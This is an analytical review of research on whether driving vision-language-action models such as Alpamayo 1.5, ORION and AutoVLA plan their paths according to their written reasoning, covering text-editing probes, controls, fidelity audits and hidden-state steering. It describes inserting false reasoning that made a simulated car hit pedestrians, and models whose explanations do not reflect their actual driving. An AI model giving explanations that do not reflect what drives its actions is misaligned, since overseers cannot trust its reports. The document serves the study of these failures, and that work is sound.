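The probe is more informative about the reasoning. In an example on a straight road, the model's text recommended the same mild acceleration and minor steering with and without the velocity offset, but the path veered left or right depending on the false velocity. The velocity must therefore have affected the path without passing through the written decision. This rules out the strict, mechanistic faithfulness that Foutter and colleagues define, though the text may still have had some influence on the path.

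In the second probe, the team mirrored the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but left its current state unchanged. Both the reinforcement-trained model and OmniDrive reversed their planned manoeuvre. In every sample the team inspected from the reinforcement-trained model, the text still correctly justified, for example, a left turn while the planned path turned right. The objection about trusting the instruments is weaker here, because the false history conflicted with the car's current velocity as well as with the scene. But such conflicts would be rare on the road, so the probe shows which input determines the path when inputs conflict, not how often text and path disagree in normal driving.

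### Evidence that reasoning improves driving

The main evidence that reasoning does help planning comes from *Alpamayo-R1*. NVIDIA trained one copy of a model on clips with written reasoning and another on the same clips with only the driver's path, then ran both through 75 difficult 20-second scenarios in AlpaSim, its closed-loop simulator. The rate at which the car left the road was 17 per cent without reasoning and 11 per cent with it. *Training Cars to Reason*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, and NVIDIA's own overview both mislabel these figures as rates of close encounters with other vehicles.

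The fall in off-road driving is only four or five scenarios, and the stated uncertainties are 3 and 2 percentage points. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres, but when NVIDIA left out close encounters in which another vehicle ran into the back of the car, the two models' averages were nearly equal, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres.

The open-loop results are more useful because they help explain why the two studies seem to disagree. NVIDIA also trained a third copy, which outputs the car's manoeuvres and then a path, without reasons. Each figure below is the average error, in metres, of the best of six attempts by a model that has half a billion parameters and is given its route.

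| What the model writes | Ordinary driving, 3 s | Ordinary driving, 6 s | Hard cases, 3 s | Hard cases, 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.262 | 0.834 | 0.315 | 0.994 |
| Manoeuvres, then path | 0.264 | 0.821 | 0.301 | 0.928 |
| Reasoning, then path | 0.254 | 0.794 | 0.290 | 0.868 |

Over three seconds of ordinary driving, reasoning improved the path by 8 millimetres, which fits DriveMind's finding that it makes almost no difference at that range. In hard cases over six seconds, the improvement was nearly 13 centimetres, or about 13 per cent. The car's current motion is a weaker guide to where it should be after six seconds than after three, so reasoning can contribute more. About half of the improvement in those cases appeared when the model only named its manoeuvres. Counting only the best of six attempts may also favour reasoning, since a model that reasons differently on each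 attempt could cover more of the possible paths without getting better at choosing between them.

Better explanations do not necessarily lead to better driving. When NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reward only the quality of the reasoning, as judged by another AI model, the average reasoning grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the error of the most likely path grew slightly, from 2.12 to 2.19 metres, and reasoning-action consistency fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The error fell, to 1.92 metres, only after NVIDIA added a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the path.

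### A small model that writes nothing

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) presented a driving model that generates no text and scored above both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim. With 68 million parameters, it is about 150 times smaller than Alpamayo 1. Its inputs are two images from a front camera, taken a second apart, the car's speed and, optionally, points along the route. KE:SAI trained it in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, whereas Alpamayo 1 was trained on 80,000 hours.

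The training method addresses the same kind of shortcut that Song and colleagues found. Researchers have long known it as the copycat problem. A model learns to continue at its current speed, so it brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. KE:SAI first trained the network to recognise roads and objects without telling it the car's speed. It then added a planner that receives the speed, and introduced route points last. Three-quarters of the training samples in that final stage contained no route points, so the model still had to work out where to drive from the images. The copycat problem therefore isn't limited to models that write reasons, and developers can tackle it by controlling when a model gets each input.

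This result shows that a model can reach Alpamayo's level in AlpaSim without written reasoning. The two systems differ in almost everything else, so the result doesn't show whether Alpamayo would drive as well without its reasoning. KE:SAI's training data also included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have given its model an advantage there.

AlpaSim figures from different papers are not comparable either. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a paper on another driving model, reran Alpamayo 1.5 and found close encounters in 37 per cent of scenarios, including 11 per cent where Alpamayo was at fault. NVIDIA had reported close encounters in 3 per cent of scenarios for the earlier Alpamayo-R1. A newer version is unlikely to be twelve times worse, so most of the gap probably comes from the choice of scenarios and settings.

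### Why driving scores cannot settle faithfulness

All the comparisons between models with and without reasoning measure whether reasoning improves planning, which it can do without being faithful. For example, learning to write about pedestrians may teach a network to recognise them better, and its planner could then use that ability without using the written explanation. Generating text also gives the model more computation before it chooses a path, which might help whatever the words are.

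Reasoning could also be faithful without improving anything. Suppose one model writes "yield to the pedestrian" and brakes because of that sentence, while another, trained without text, brakes in response to the image. Both would get the same score, so removing reasoning from the training data would appear to make no difference, even though the first model's explanation was faithful.

Manalu and colleagues object that DriveMind compares separately trained models, which cannot show whether any one model's path depends on the content of its text. Testing this requires changing a single trained model's text while keeping the scene the same. The revised version of *More Than Meets the Eye?* includes one such test, in which replacing the stated decision with an incompatible one left the closed-loop score at 92.17.

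## What happens to the trajectory when the reasoning is edited

Three studies from 2026 replaced the text that finished models had written, kept the scene the same and recorded what happened to the path. All three tested Alpamayo 1.5, and their conclusions conflict. Manalu and colleagues describe its reasoning as only weakly coupled to its driving. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, calls the influence of the text strongly causal. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found no influence, but that finding comes from a single scene. Much of the disagreement comes from how the three teams measured influence.

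### From an edited sentence to a new path

Suppose Alpamayo 1.5 comes up behind a truck that blocks the left side of its lane, and writes that it will nudge right. Manalu and colleagues save the path the model plans after this sentence. They then replace the sentence with one in which the truck is on the right and the car nudges left, and have the model plan again with the same images, ego state and random seed. Keeping the seed matters because Alpamayo builds each path from random noise, so a different seed could change the path even without the edit. The distance between the two paths is the raw effect of the edit.

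Some of that effect may have nothing to do with meaning. Any change of wording changes the numbers that the planner receives, so the path might move a little when "slow down" becomes "reduce speed". To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues have another language model paraphrase the original sentence, measure how far the paraphrase moves the path, and subtract the result:

$$\Delta_T(s) = D\big(a_T(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big) - D\big(a_{\text{para}}(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)$$

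Here s is the scene, D is a distance such as the ADE, and $a_{\text{self}}$, $a_T$ and $a_{\text{para}}$ are the paths that follow the model's own sentence, the edited sentence and the paraphrase. If the edit moves a path by 0.9 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the paired difference is 0.6 metres. A value near zero means changing the meaning moved the path no more than changing the wording did.

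When Manalu and colleagues reversed Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision in this way, the average paired difference was 0.639 metres. When they blanked the model's cameras for comparison, its path moved by 3.28 metres. Reversing the decision therefore had about 19 per cent of the effect of removing the images, which the researchers consider small.

But the comparison doesn't show how far the path should have moved. Passing a truck on the left instead of the right may require moving a metre or two sideways for a few seconds, whereas a model that has lost its cameras could plan almost anything. So a model that carried out every edited decision in full might still score far below 100 per cent.

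### Five edits, four models

Manalu and colleagues edited the text in five ways. They deleted it, replaced it with an equally long string of full stops, swapped in a decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision as a different one, or negated the decision with a fixed template. The template changes "stop to yield to the pedestrian", for example, to say that the path is clear and the car should carry on at its current speed. They ran the edits on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set of annotated city drives, and on 349 recorded events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The table gives the average paired difference in metres (ADE), and its last column gives the effect of blanking the cameras.

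| Model and dataset | Deleted | Full stops | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
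| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, having some text matters more than what it means. Negating AutoVLA's decision on DriveLM moved the path by less than 2 centimetres more than a paraphrase did, while deleting the text moved it by 45 centimetres. Deletion alone doesn't show that a model uses its reasoning, though, because a model that has nearly always planned with text may plan differently without it simply because the input is unfamiliar. The settings also matter. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) ran AutoVLA on another dataset in *ReactBench-AD*, and it produced the same generic text for every scene, which would have left nothing specific to edit.

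Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. All three edits that changed the decision had sizeable effects, but deleting the sentence had barely more effect than paraphrasing it. On most drives, the images and the ego state apparently give the planner what it needs, and the model's own sentence adds little. A false sentence has an effect because it conflicts with the images, and the path moves partly towards what the sentence describes.

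Alpamayo 1 is less consistent than version 1.5. Rewriting its stated decision had a large effect on the trajectory, while swapping or negating the decision had a small one. If the decision's meaning consistently influenced the trajectory, the three edits should have had more similar effects. Reinforcement learning may explain why version 1.5 is more consistent, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

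### Taking the object out of the picture

Manalu and colleagues also changed the scene and let the models write new text. They erased the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera frame in which it appeared. The editing tool also removed shadows and reflections, since a truck's shadow could have revealed the truck. After rejecting flawed edits, they had 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

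The new reasoning never mentioned the erased object as present or relevant in these cases. This is good evidence that the objects named in the text depend on the images. However, the path did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning first described nudging right around a truck. With the truck erased, it described nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues show such mismatches but don't report how often they occur.

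Erasing a truck changes the input to both the text and the path, so the experiment couldn't have shown that one affects the other, even if they had changed together every time.

### Stated direction and end point

Manalu and colleagues used a simpler check that requires no edits. They took every scene in which a model's written reasoning included a move to the left or right, and looked at which side its path ended on.

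| Model and dataset | Ended on the stated side | Share | Median gap between "left" and "right" end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | – |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

The directions that the Alpamayo models state match their trajectories no more often than they would by chance, and Manalu and colleagues conclude that a stated "left" or "right" gives almost no information about where the car will go. But the trajectory's end point is a poor way to judge the small manoeuvres that Alpamayo often describes. A car that nudges right around a truck and returns to its lane within the 6.4 seconds of the plan ends up roughly where it would have been without the nudge, so a few centimetres could determine whether it counts as having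 gone left or right.

Curved roads are a bigger problem. If left and right are measured from the car's current heading, as is usual, a car that follows a gentle bend drifts sideways by about

$$y \approx \frac{s^2}{2R}$$

where s is the distance travelled and R is the radius of the bend. At 10 metres per second the car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, its end point is then about 4.1 metres to the left. If the car also keeps half a metre to the right to clear a parked van, it still ends 3.6 metres to the left, and the test counts a correctly executed "nudge right" as a contradiction.

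The median gap of 1 centimetre is somewhat harder to dismiss, because left-hand and right-hand bends should roughly cancel out over many scenes, leaving any lasting nudges visible. But they may not cancel well in a sample of 155, and the end point would still miss any nudge the car had already completed. A fairer test would measure the path's largest sideways departure from the lane centre. Without it, the result shows only that Alpamayo's stated direction doesn't predict the end point, not that the car fails to make the manoeuvre.

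AutoVLA's high score has a different weakness. A gap of 7 metres suggests that its "left" and "right" mostly refer to turns at junctions, which an end point captures easily. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left can produce both text about turning left and a path that does so. Text and path can therefore agree 93 per cent of the time even though AutoVLA's path responded only weakly when the decision in its text was edited.

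### Agreement without influence

This is the difference between correlation and causal influence. For a trace z that calls for slowing down, it is the difference between two probabilities:

$$P(\text{car slows} \mid z) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{car slows} \mid do(z))$$

On the left, the model generated z itself, and whatever led it to do so, such as a red light, may also have slowed the car. Only the probability on the right measures the text's effect, because there an experimenter sets z regardless of the scene.

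Nguyen and colleagues looked at both sides for ORION, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They built scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, each built around one pedestrian, stopped car, traffic light or stop sign. Three language models labelled, by majority vote, what each reasoning trace mentioned and which action it stated. A human who labelled 200 traces agreed almost perfectly with the majority labels.

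Nguyen and colleagues scored the match between text and path by assigning each a set of plausible actions (accelerate, maintain or decelerate) and checking whether the sets overlapped. The table compares these scores with the effect of inserting false text into the reasoning for a scene on an otherwise empty city street.

| Measure | ORION | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a pedestrian standing in the lane, 10–20 m ahead | 25% | 76% |
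| Mentions something that isn't there, same scene | 60% | 18% |
| Text matches planned speed, stopped car 10–20 m ahead | 92% | 13% |
| Text matches planned speed, crossing pedestrian under 10 m ahead | 92% | 47% |
| Change in planned distance after inserted text about a pedestrian blocking the lane | +0.19 m over 3 s | −0.35 m over 2 s |

ORION's text is often wrong about the street. When it mentioned a nearby red light, it gave the right colour only 54 per cent of the time, and Nguyen and colleagues found that 14 per cent of the answers they inspected were self-contradictory. Yet ORION's stated actions match its driving much better than Alpamayo 1.5's do. Someone with only these scores might well choose ORION as the model whose explanations reflect its decisions.

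Timing partly explains Alpamayo's low scores. The car slows early and is already crawling when it nears the obstacle, but the text still calls for braking. At moderate speeds the metric counts a change of less than 10 per cent as maintaining speed, so it records a mismatch even though the car slowed a few seconds earlier. The two models also ran with different controllers, which could affect the planned speeds that the metric uses.

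Before inserting false text, Nguyen and colleagues ran a control called self-splice. They took the text a model had just written, reinserted it by the method they would use for false text, and had the model plan again. For the Alpamayo models, the new path was identical to the old one, as were the keys and values that the action expert reads. For ORION, the paths differed by less than 2 millimetres. These results show that the insertion method doesn't disturb the model. Self-splice can't show whether the model reacts to meaning or only to unfamiliar wording, so the paraphrase control tests that.

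To test whether ORION's planned path depends on the meaning of its reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues compared a meaningful text with scrambled and repeated words. ORION had written the text as it braked, although the text described a clear road and advised keeping speed. Inserting it at every step of other drives shortened the planned path by an average of 0.43 metres over three seconds. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.42 metres. The word "depicts", repeated to the same length, shortened it by 0.82 metres, and 150 repetitions in each answer shortened it by 3.7 metres.

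When the inserted text described a pedestrian blocking the lane and told the car to stop, ORION drove faster, averaging 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5. Inserting "depicts" three times had about the same effect. ORION's text therefore does affect its path, but through features such as length and particular words. Its stated and planned actions must match well for another reason, most likely because the images determine both. Manalu and colleagues found that reversing ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase, which supports this explanation.

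### A pedestrian who exists only in the text

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the edited reasoning. On the empty street, a sentence telling it to stop for a pedestrian shortened the planned path by 35 centimetres over two seconds, and a sentence about a stationary car shortened it by 39 centimetres. A sentence about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 8 centimetres. A general reaction to strange text would not easily explain these opposite effects. In Alpamayo 1, the two braking sentences shortened the path by only 4 and 7 centimetres.

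Nguyen and colleagues then let Alpamayo 1.5 drive while they inserted the same sentence at every step. After 5.9 seconds the car was 15 metres behind its normal position with the imaginary pedestrian, and 20 metres behind with the imaginary car. Small changes add up in closed-loop driving because the car's lower speed becomes part of the ego state for the next plan.

In the most worrying test, Nguyen and colleagues put a real obstacle in the simulated street and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The car always stopped without the false text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the centre of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane. They infer that text can override the images when an obstacle is inconspicuous but not when it dominates the view. The test used only three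 obstacles and four trials per condition, so it shows that such crashes can happen but not how conspicuous an obstacle has to be to prevent them.

When a model's path depends on its text, a false "road is clear" can make the path unsafe. ORION would be safe from this because its path doesn't depend on the meaning of its text, but for the same reason its text cannot explain its driving.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that their figures for Alpamayo are probably upper bounds. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real roads, so CARLA's images are unfamiliar to it, and a model that gets less from the images may give more weight to the text. On a quiet suburban route, the model got stuck in all four attempts and wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there.

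### A null result from one scene

Most of *CausalDriveBench* tests whether models can tell what is causing the car's behaviour. Chembu and colleagues wrote 7,285 questions for this about scenes from nuScenes, a public set of real drives. At a junction, for example, the green light may be the reason the car is moving, a pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk could become a reason to stop, and a van parked at the side is irrelevant. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37 per cent correctly, below the 46 per cent expected from guessing, while Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the family Alpamayo was built on, reached 71 per cent. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, which may have lowered some scores.

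Across 13 models, the ability to answer these questions was unrelated to the accuracy of the planned path. Chembu and colleagues call language and planning "statistically decoupled". But this is a comparison between models, so it doesn't show whether any one model's text affects its own path. A model could do badly on questions about causes and still brake because it had written "stop".

Chembu and colleagues separately tested one scene, in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the model's reasoning with five alternatives: a pedestrian approaching the crosswalk, a red light that called for emergency braking, an instruction to accelerate, a left turn and a right turn. They repeated the test with the images, the ego state or both hidden. Alpamayo 1.5's five paths stayed close together in every case. OpenREAD, another driving VLA, behaved the same way when it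 had images, but its paths spread out when the images were hidden.

Chembu and colleagues take this to mean that Alpamayo's planner uses the images and the ego state but never the reasoning. Elsewhere in the paper they more cautiously limit the claim to this one scene. Even for this scene the result is odd. With the images and ego state hidden, the five cases differed only in the inserted reasoning, so a planner that attends to the text should have produced at least slightly different paths. The paths would also be identical if the new text never reached the planner. Self-splice and a comparison of the stored keys and values could have ruled this out, but Chembu and colleagues describe no such check.

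Another test in the same study suggests that text can affect the planned path. In their prompts, Chembu and colleagues described 1,000 imaginary changes to the recorded scenes, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk, and asked each model for a new path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 99 per cent of cases, but Alpamayo 1.5's in only 34 per cent. This test may not have used the same part of Alpamayo as the earlier one, because the prompt told the model to write coordinates as text, whereas its normal path comes from the action expert.

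### Why the results for Alpamayo 1.5 differ

| | Manalu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Real, from NVIDIA's own dataset | Simulated | Real, from another dataset |
| Extent | 349 events, three seeds | Two empty routes, plus obstacle trials | One scene |
| Inserted text | A different decision, on speed or direction | Stop or accelerate | Brake, accelerate or turn |
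| Control | Paraphrase | Self-splice | None described |
| Yardstick | Share of the effect of blanked cameras | Effect relative to its own variation | Whether the plotted paths separate |
| Conclusion | Weak influence | Strong influence | No influence |

The yardsticks account for most of the gap between "weak" and "strong". Nguyen and colleagues report an effect size of about −1, which means that the average shortening was about as large as the typical variation from one step to the next. This shows that the effect is consistent, but a consistent effect can be small. If a car loses 0.35 metres over two seconds through steady braking, then from

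$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

the extra braking is only about 0.17 metres per second squared. A driver braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, would lose 4 metres in that time. The inserted sentence told the car to stop, and the planner responded with a small fraction of the braking that a stop requires.

If the same braking continued for the full 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo plan, the car would end up about 3.5 metres short of where it would otherwise be. In Manalu and colleagues' test, rewriting the decision moved the end point 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. The two results are of similar size, though the comparison is rough because the 2.1-metre figure mixes changes in speed with changes in direction. The smaller result comes from images closer to Alpamayo's training data, where Nguyen and colleagues predicted a smaller effect.

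Nguyen and colleagues tested only braking and accelerating on open road, while the coin-toss result in Manalu and colleagues' study concerns left and right. Alpamayo 1.5 may take some of its speed from the text and nearly all of its steering from the images. That would be sensible, because lane markings largely determine where the car can go but not how fast. Splitting the existing results into forward and sideways movement would test this idea, which the ADE cannot do because it ignores direction.

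Theodoridis and colleagues tested braking on familiar images. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into 1,045 real clips from NVIDIA's dataset and had Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 generate reasoning for both versions of each clip. Then they swapped the texts, so that a clip with a pedestrian might be paired with reasoning that described an empty road, or the reverse. Showing the obstacle in the images prevented far more collisions than describing it in the text. When the obstacle was visible, the reasoning written for that scene led to a safer path than the reasoning written for the empty road. Both models still collided in most cases even when given an explicit instruction to stop immediately.

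This is consistent with the reasoning having a real but weak influence on the trajectory. A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian 20 metres away has to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared to stop in time. If a sentence in the reasoning adds less than a tenth of that deceleration, it will rarely prevent the collision, so a test that counts collisions will mostly miss its effect.

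Chembu and colleagues' probe could also have missed an effect this small. Over three seconds, extra braking of 0.17 metres per second squared shortens the path by about 0.8 metres. On a plot of a straight road seen from above, a slower car's path follows the same line and ends slightly sooner, so the difference is easy to overlook. Unfamiliar images don't explain the null result, because nuScenes is also unfamiliar to Alpamayo, and by Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning this should have increased the influence of the text. A small effect doesn't explain why the paths stayed together when all other evidence was hidden, so a failed insertion is the more likely explanation for that result.

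*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* used 100 clips to estimate which parts of Alpamayo 1.5's backbone matter most for an accurate path. In the later layers, the importance was spread over images, text and ego history. This is hard to reconcile with a planner that ignores the text, but it doesn't show that the words themselves matter, because the stored text can also carry visual information.

The evidence suggests that the meaning of the reasoning modestly influences Alpamayo 1.5's path, mainly its speed. The size of this influence probably depends on how much choice the scene allows. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, edited the reasoning of a simulated robot arm and found that false reasoning did most harm in tasks where the image fitted several goals and only language determined which was meant. Driving scenes seldom allow that much choice. Nguyen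 and colleagues' empty street comes closest, since a car can safely drive there at many speeds. A better test would use scenes with two equally safe manoeuvres, such as passing a stopped van on either side, and check whether changing "left" to "right" in the reasoning changes the side on which the car passes.

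## Whether the stated reasons match the scene and the manoeuvre

Editing a reasoning trace shows whether the text affects the path, but not whether the unedited text is true. A passenger who reads "stop for the pedestrian" needs to know that there is a pedestrian and that the car is about to stop. In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) checked whether Alpamayo-R1's reasoning matched the scene and the manoeuvre. They ran the model on 100 recorded drives from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset, three times each with different random seeds, and compared the 300 outputs with the dataset's labels. They report an overall reasoning fidelity of 42.5 per cent and 94 missed pedestrians. In 37.9 per cent of the cases where the text described a stop, the planned path kept the car moving.

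These figures sound alarming, but they depend heavily on what counted as a match.

### The missing pedestrians

Mayumu and colleagues searched each text for keywords from ten categories of object. They then looked for those objects among the ones that the dataset's software had labelled within half a second of the prediction. Their score for a text r, which they call entity fidelity, is

$$F_{\text{entity}} = \frac{|E(r) \cap E^{*}|}{|E(r) \cup E^{*}_{\text{rel}}|}$$

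where E(r) is the set of objects the text names, E* the set of objects in the scene, and E*_rel the subset close enough to count as relevant. Naming an object that isn't there lowers the score, and so does leaving out a relevant one. Suppose the car is following a van, with another car in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement, and the model writes "keep distance to the lead vehicle". The sentence is true and probably gives the right reason, but it names one relevant object out of three, so it scores 33 per cent. The average score in the audit was 35.3 per cent.

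Most of what the model mentioned was in the scene. Of the lead vehicles it named, 98.1 per cent matched the labels, as did 75.4 per cent of the crossing traffic, and the overall hallucination rate was 8.9 per cent. Omissions therefore probably explain most of the low score. In simulated pedestrian scenes, Nguyen and colleagues found hallucination rates of 3 to 21 per cent for the Alpamayo models and 60 to 72 per cent for ORION.

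But NVIDIA designed the traces in *Alpamayo-R1* to name only the factors that motivate the decision, so the model may have detected a pedestrian the text doesn't mention. Mayumu and colleagues count a pedestrian as relevant anywhere within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, so somebody walking along the pavement 20 metres behind the car counts as missed if the trace doesn't mention them. Some of the 94 may be dangerous oversights, but the count doesn't separate them from harmless omissions.

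The 94 cases are also runs of the model, not separate scenes, so the same pedestrian can count three times. They make up a third of the 282 runs with labelled obstacles. Because three runs on one drive cover the same street, the effective sample size is closer to 100 than to 300. At that size, a share of one third has a 95 per cent margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points either way.

The headline figure of 42.5 per cent equals the average of entity fidelity and a separate score for whether the path carried out the stated action, which was 49.6 per cent. Mayumu and colleagues describe the figure as how often the text matched the scene, although half of it concerns the path. Average path error was 2.28 metres in runs with low fidelity and 1.69 metres in the rest, and they suggest using fidelity as a warning signal. That might work, but crowded streets could explain the link between low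 fidelity and path error, since they contain more objects for an explanation to omit and are harder to drive through.

### What counts as stopping

Mayumu and colleagues compared the manoeuvre stated in the text with the planned path. They counted a stop as carried out if the car's speed at the end of the plan was below 0.5 metres per second. By this test, 62.1 per cent of announced stops were carried out, and the planned path slowed noticeably in 69 per cent of the cases where the text announced slowing. Every path paired with "keep lane" or "nudge" passed. The result for nudges conflicts with the chance-level result that Manalu and colleagues found for stated directions. The audit gives no formula for judging nudges that could explain the difference.

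Mayumu and colleagues suggest that stops fail because Alpamayo's action expert, which produces the path, has no explicit mechanism for committing to a speed. This is unlikely, because the action expert outputs an acceleration for every tenth of a second and so controls speed directly.

The timing of the test probably explains some of the failures. A model may correctly give "stop for the red light" as the car's current action while planning to set off within the next few seconds. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Same, Act Differently*, found such cases when they ran Alpamayo 1.5 on 1,181 clips. In 19 of the clips where the model wrote "Stop for the red traffic light", the plan ended with the car moving. The car had started from a standstill in all 19.

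Feng and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-14B, predict from each sentence, without the images or the path, whether the car would be at rest after 6.4 seconds. It predicted 382 stops, and in 139 of these cases (36.4 per cent) the car was still moving or had set off again. That is close to the audit's 37.9 per cent, but both studies use the same speed threshold and check only the end of the plan, so they have the same weakness. Neither figure measures how often Alpamayo generates a decision to stop but plans a path without one. Measuring that would require checking whether the car stops at any time in the plan, and separating cars that are already stationary from those that still have to brake.

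The audit's average consistency of 48.3 per cent is harder to interpret. Mayumu and colleagues rate 160 of the 300 runs (53.3 per cent) as having low consistency but count only 78 mismatches between text and path, so at least 82 runs must have scored low for some other reason. Perhaps the keyword search found no testable action in the text, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

### One sentence, many paths

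A true explanation can still reveal little about what the car will do. Feng and colleagues found only 258 different sentences across their 1,181 clips. The most common, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle since it is directly ahead in our lane", accompanied 245 plans, in which the car travelled between 10 and 208 metres. The sentence could be correct at both extremes, though 10 metres suggests a traffic jam and 208 metres a motorway.

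In 84.3 per cent of clips, the language model that was given only the sentences correctly predicted whether the car would end at rest. Always predicting that it would still be moving would have been right in 75.5 per cent. Feng and colleagues also tested pairs of clips in which only one ended at rest. Ranking by the model's estimates put the pair in the right order 88 per cent of the time, and ranking by the car's initial speed, without any text, did so 82 per cent of the time. So the sentences contain information about the path, but much of it may be available from the initial speed alone.

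In 36.9 per cent of clips, the model's sentence also appeared with the opposite outcome in at least one other clip. This figure can exaggerate the ambiguity, because if 245 clips shared a sentence and one had the opposite outcome, all 245 would be counted. Feng and colleagues describe the figure as a measure of how much the sentence leaves open, not of how often it is wrong.

They then looked for the cause in the model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which the backbone chooses each word and computes the keys and values that the action expert uses. Feng and colleagues calculated the direction d in which a small change to the hidden state moves the path most. They also calculated two directions that affect how likely the model is to write the same words. The overlap is

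$$\rho = \frac{\lVert P_{\mathcal{T}}\, d \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

where $P_{\mathcal{T}}\,d$ is the part of d that lies in the plane of the two text directions. If ρ were 1, the change that moves the path most would lie entirely among those that affect the words. The average over 200 clips was 1.87 per cent.

A low overlap is weak evidence by itself, because the hidden state has thousands of dimensions and almost any two directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular. Randomly chosen directions had an overlap of 0.98 per cent, so the path direction overlapped with the text directions about twice as much as expected by chance.

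The next experiment is more convincing because Feng and colleagues changed the hidden state and measured the result. They removed the overlapping part from d and steered the model along what remained. This moved the path by 14 centimetres on average, while changes of the same size in the text directions moved it by about 3 millimetres but disturbed the model's word probabilities about 270 times as much as the steering along d did. A larger push along the path direction moved the path by half a metre and still hardly changed the word probabilities. Feng and colleagues also altered the model's camera images so that it planned a collision while writing exactly the same explanation as before.

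This confirms what Alpamayo's design suggested, that the numbers stored for each word contain information that the word itself leaves out. It doesn't show that the words have no effect, because Feng and colleagues kept them fixed while steering the hidden state. The path did change when Manalu and colleagues rewrote the stated decision.

### Agreement through a third factor

An explanation could be false even if the text and the path agreed every time. For example, a car might be behind a braking van while a pedestrian waits at the kerb. The ego state shows that the car has been slowing for the past second, and the planner continues the slowing. The language model receives the same ego state, and its training data often included sentences about pedestrians in scenes where a driver slows down, so it writes "slow down for the pedestrian". The pedestrian is there, the reason is sensible and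 the car slows as stated, but the text and the path agree only because both follow the ego state. The car would slow just the same if the pedestrian were erased from the images.

Mayumu and colleagues' formal definition would count this explanation as faithful. They propose that a perfectly faithful model satisfies

$$I(R;T \mid X) = H(T \mid X) - H(T \mid X, R) \approx 0$$

where R is the reasoning, T the trajectory and X the input. H measures uncertainty, so I is the amount that reading the text reduces uncertainty about the path for someone who already knows the input. In the example, the input determines both the text and the path, so I is zero. Now take a model that comes up behind a truck with equal room on both sides, writes "left" or "right" at random and always steers as it wrote. Here the text really does determine the path, but I is one bit and the model fails the criterion. The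 definition therefore rules out some of the influence that a faithful explanation needs. Mayumu and colleagues never estimate I from their data, so this error doesn't affect the audit's other figures.

Their test with degraded images has a related problem. They blurred the front camera's images, covered a tenth of the picture, and classed a response as faithful if both the text and the path changed. Both changed in 221 of 265 runs. But blur can change the text and the path separately. Even without blur, a new random seed changed the explanation in 88 of the 100 drives.

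Foutter and colleagues treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They first used a human evaluation of 200 samples to compare Alpamayo 1.5 with a version trained without reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two models' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The team separately checked which model's path was closer to the human driver's.

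Reinforcement learning reduced sideways error most reliably where the annotator preferred the new text. But the path also improved in some cases where the text was no better or where the annotator preferred the old text, so a more accurate path doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Foutter and colleagues call the link between the two inconclusive. They chart the results for each group without listing the rates, so it is hard to tell how weak the link is.

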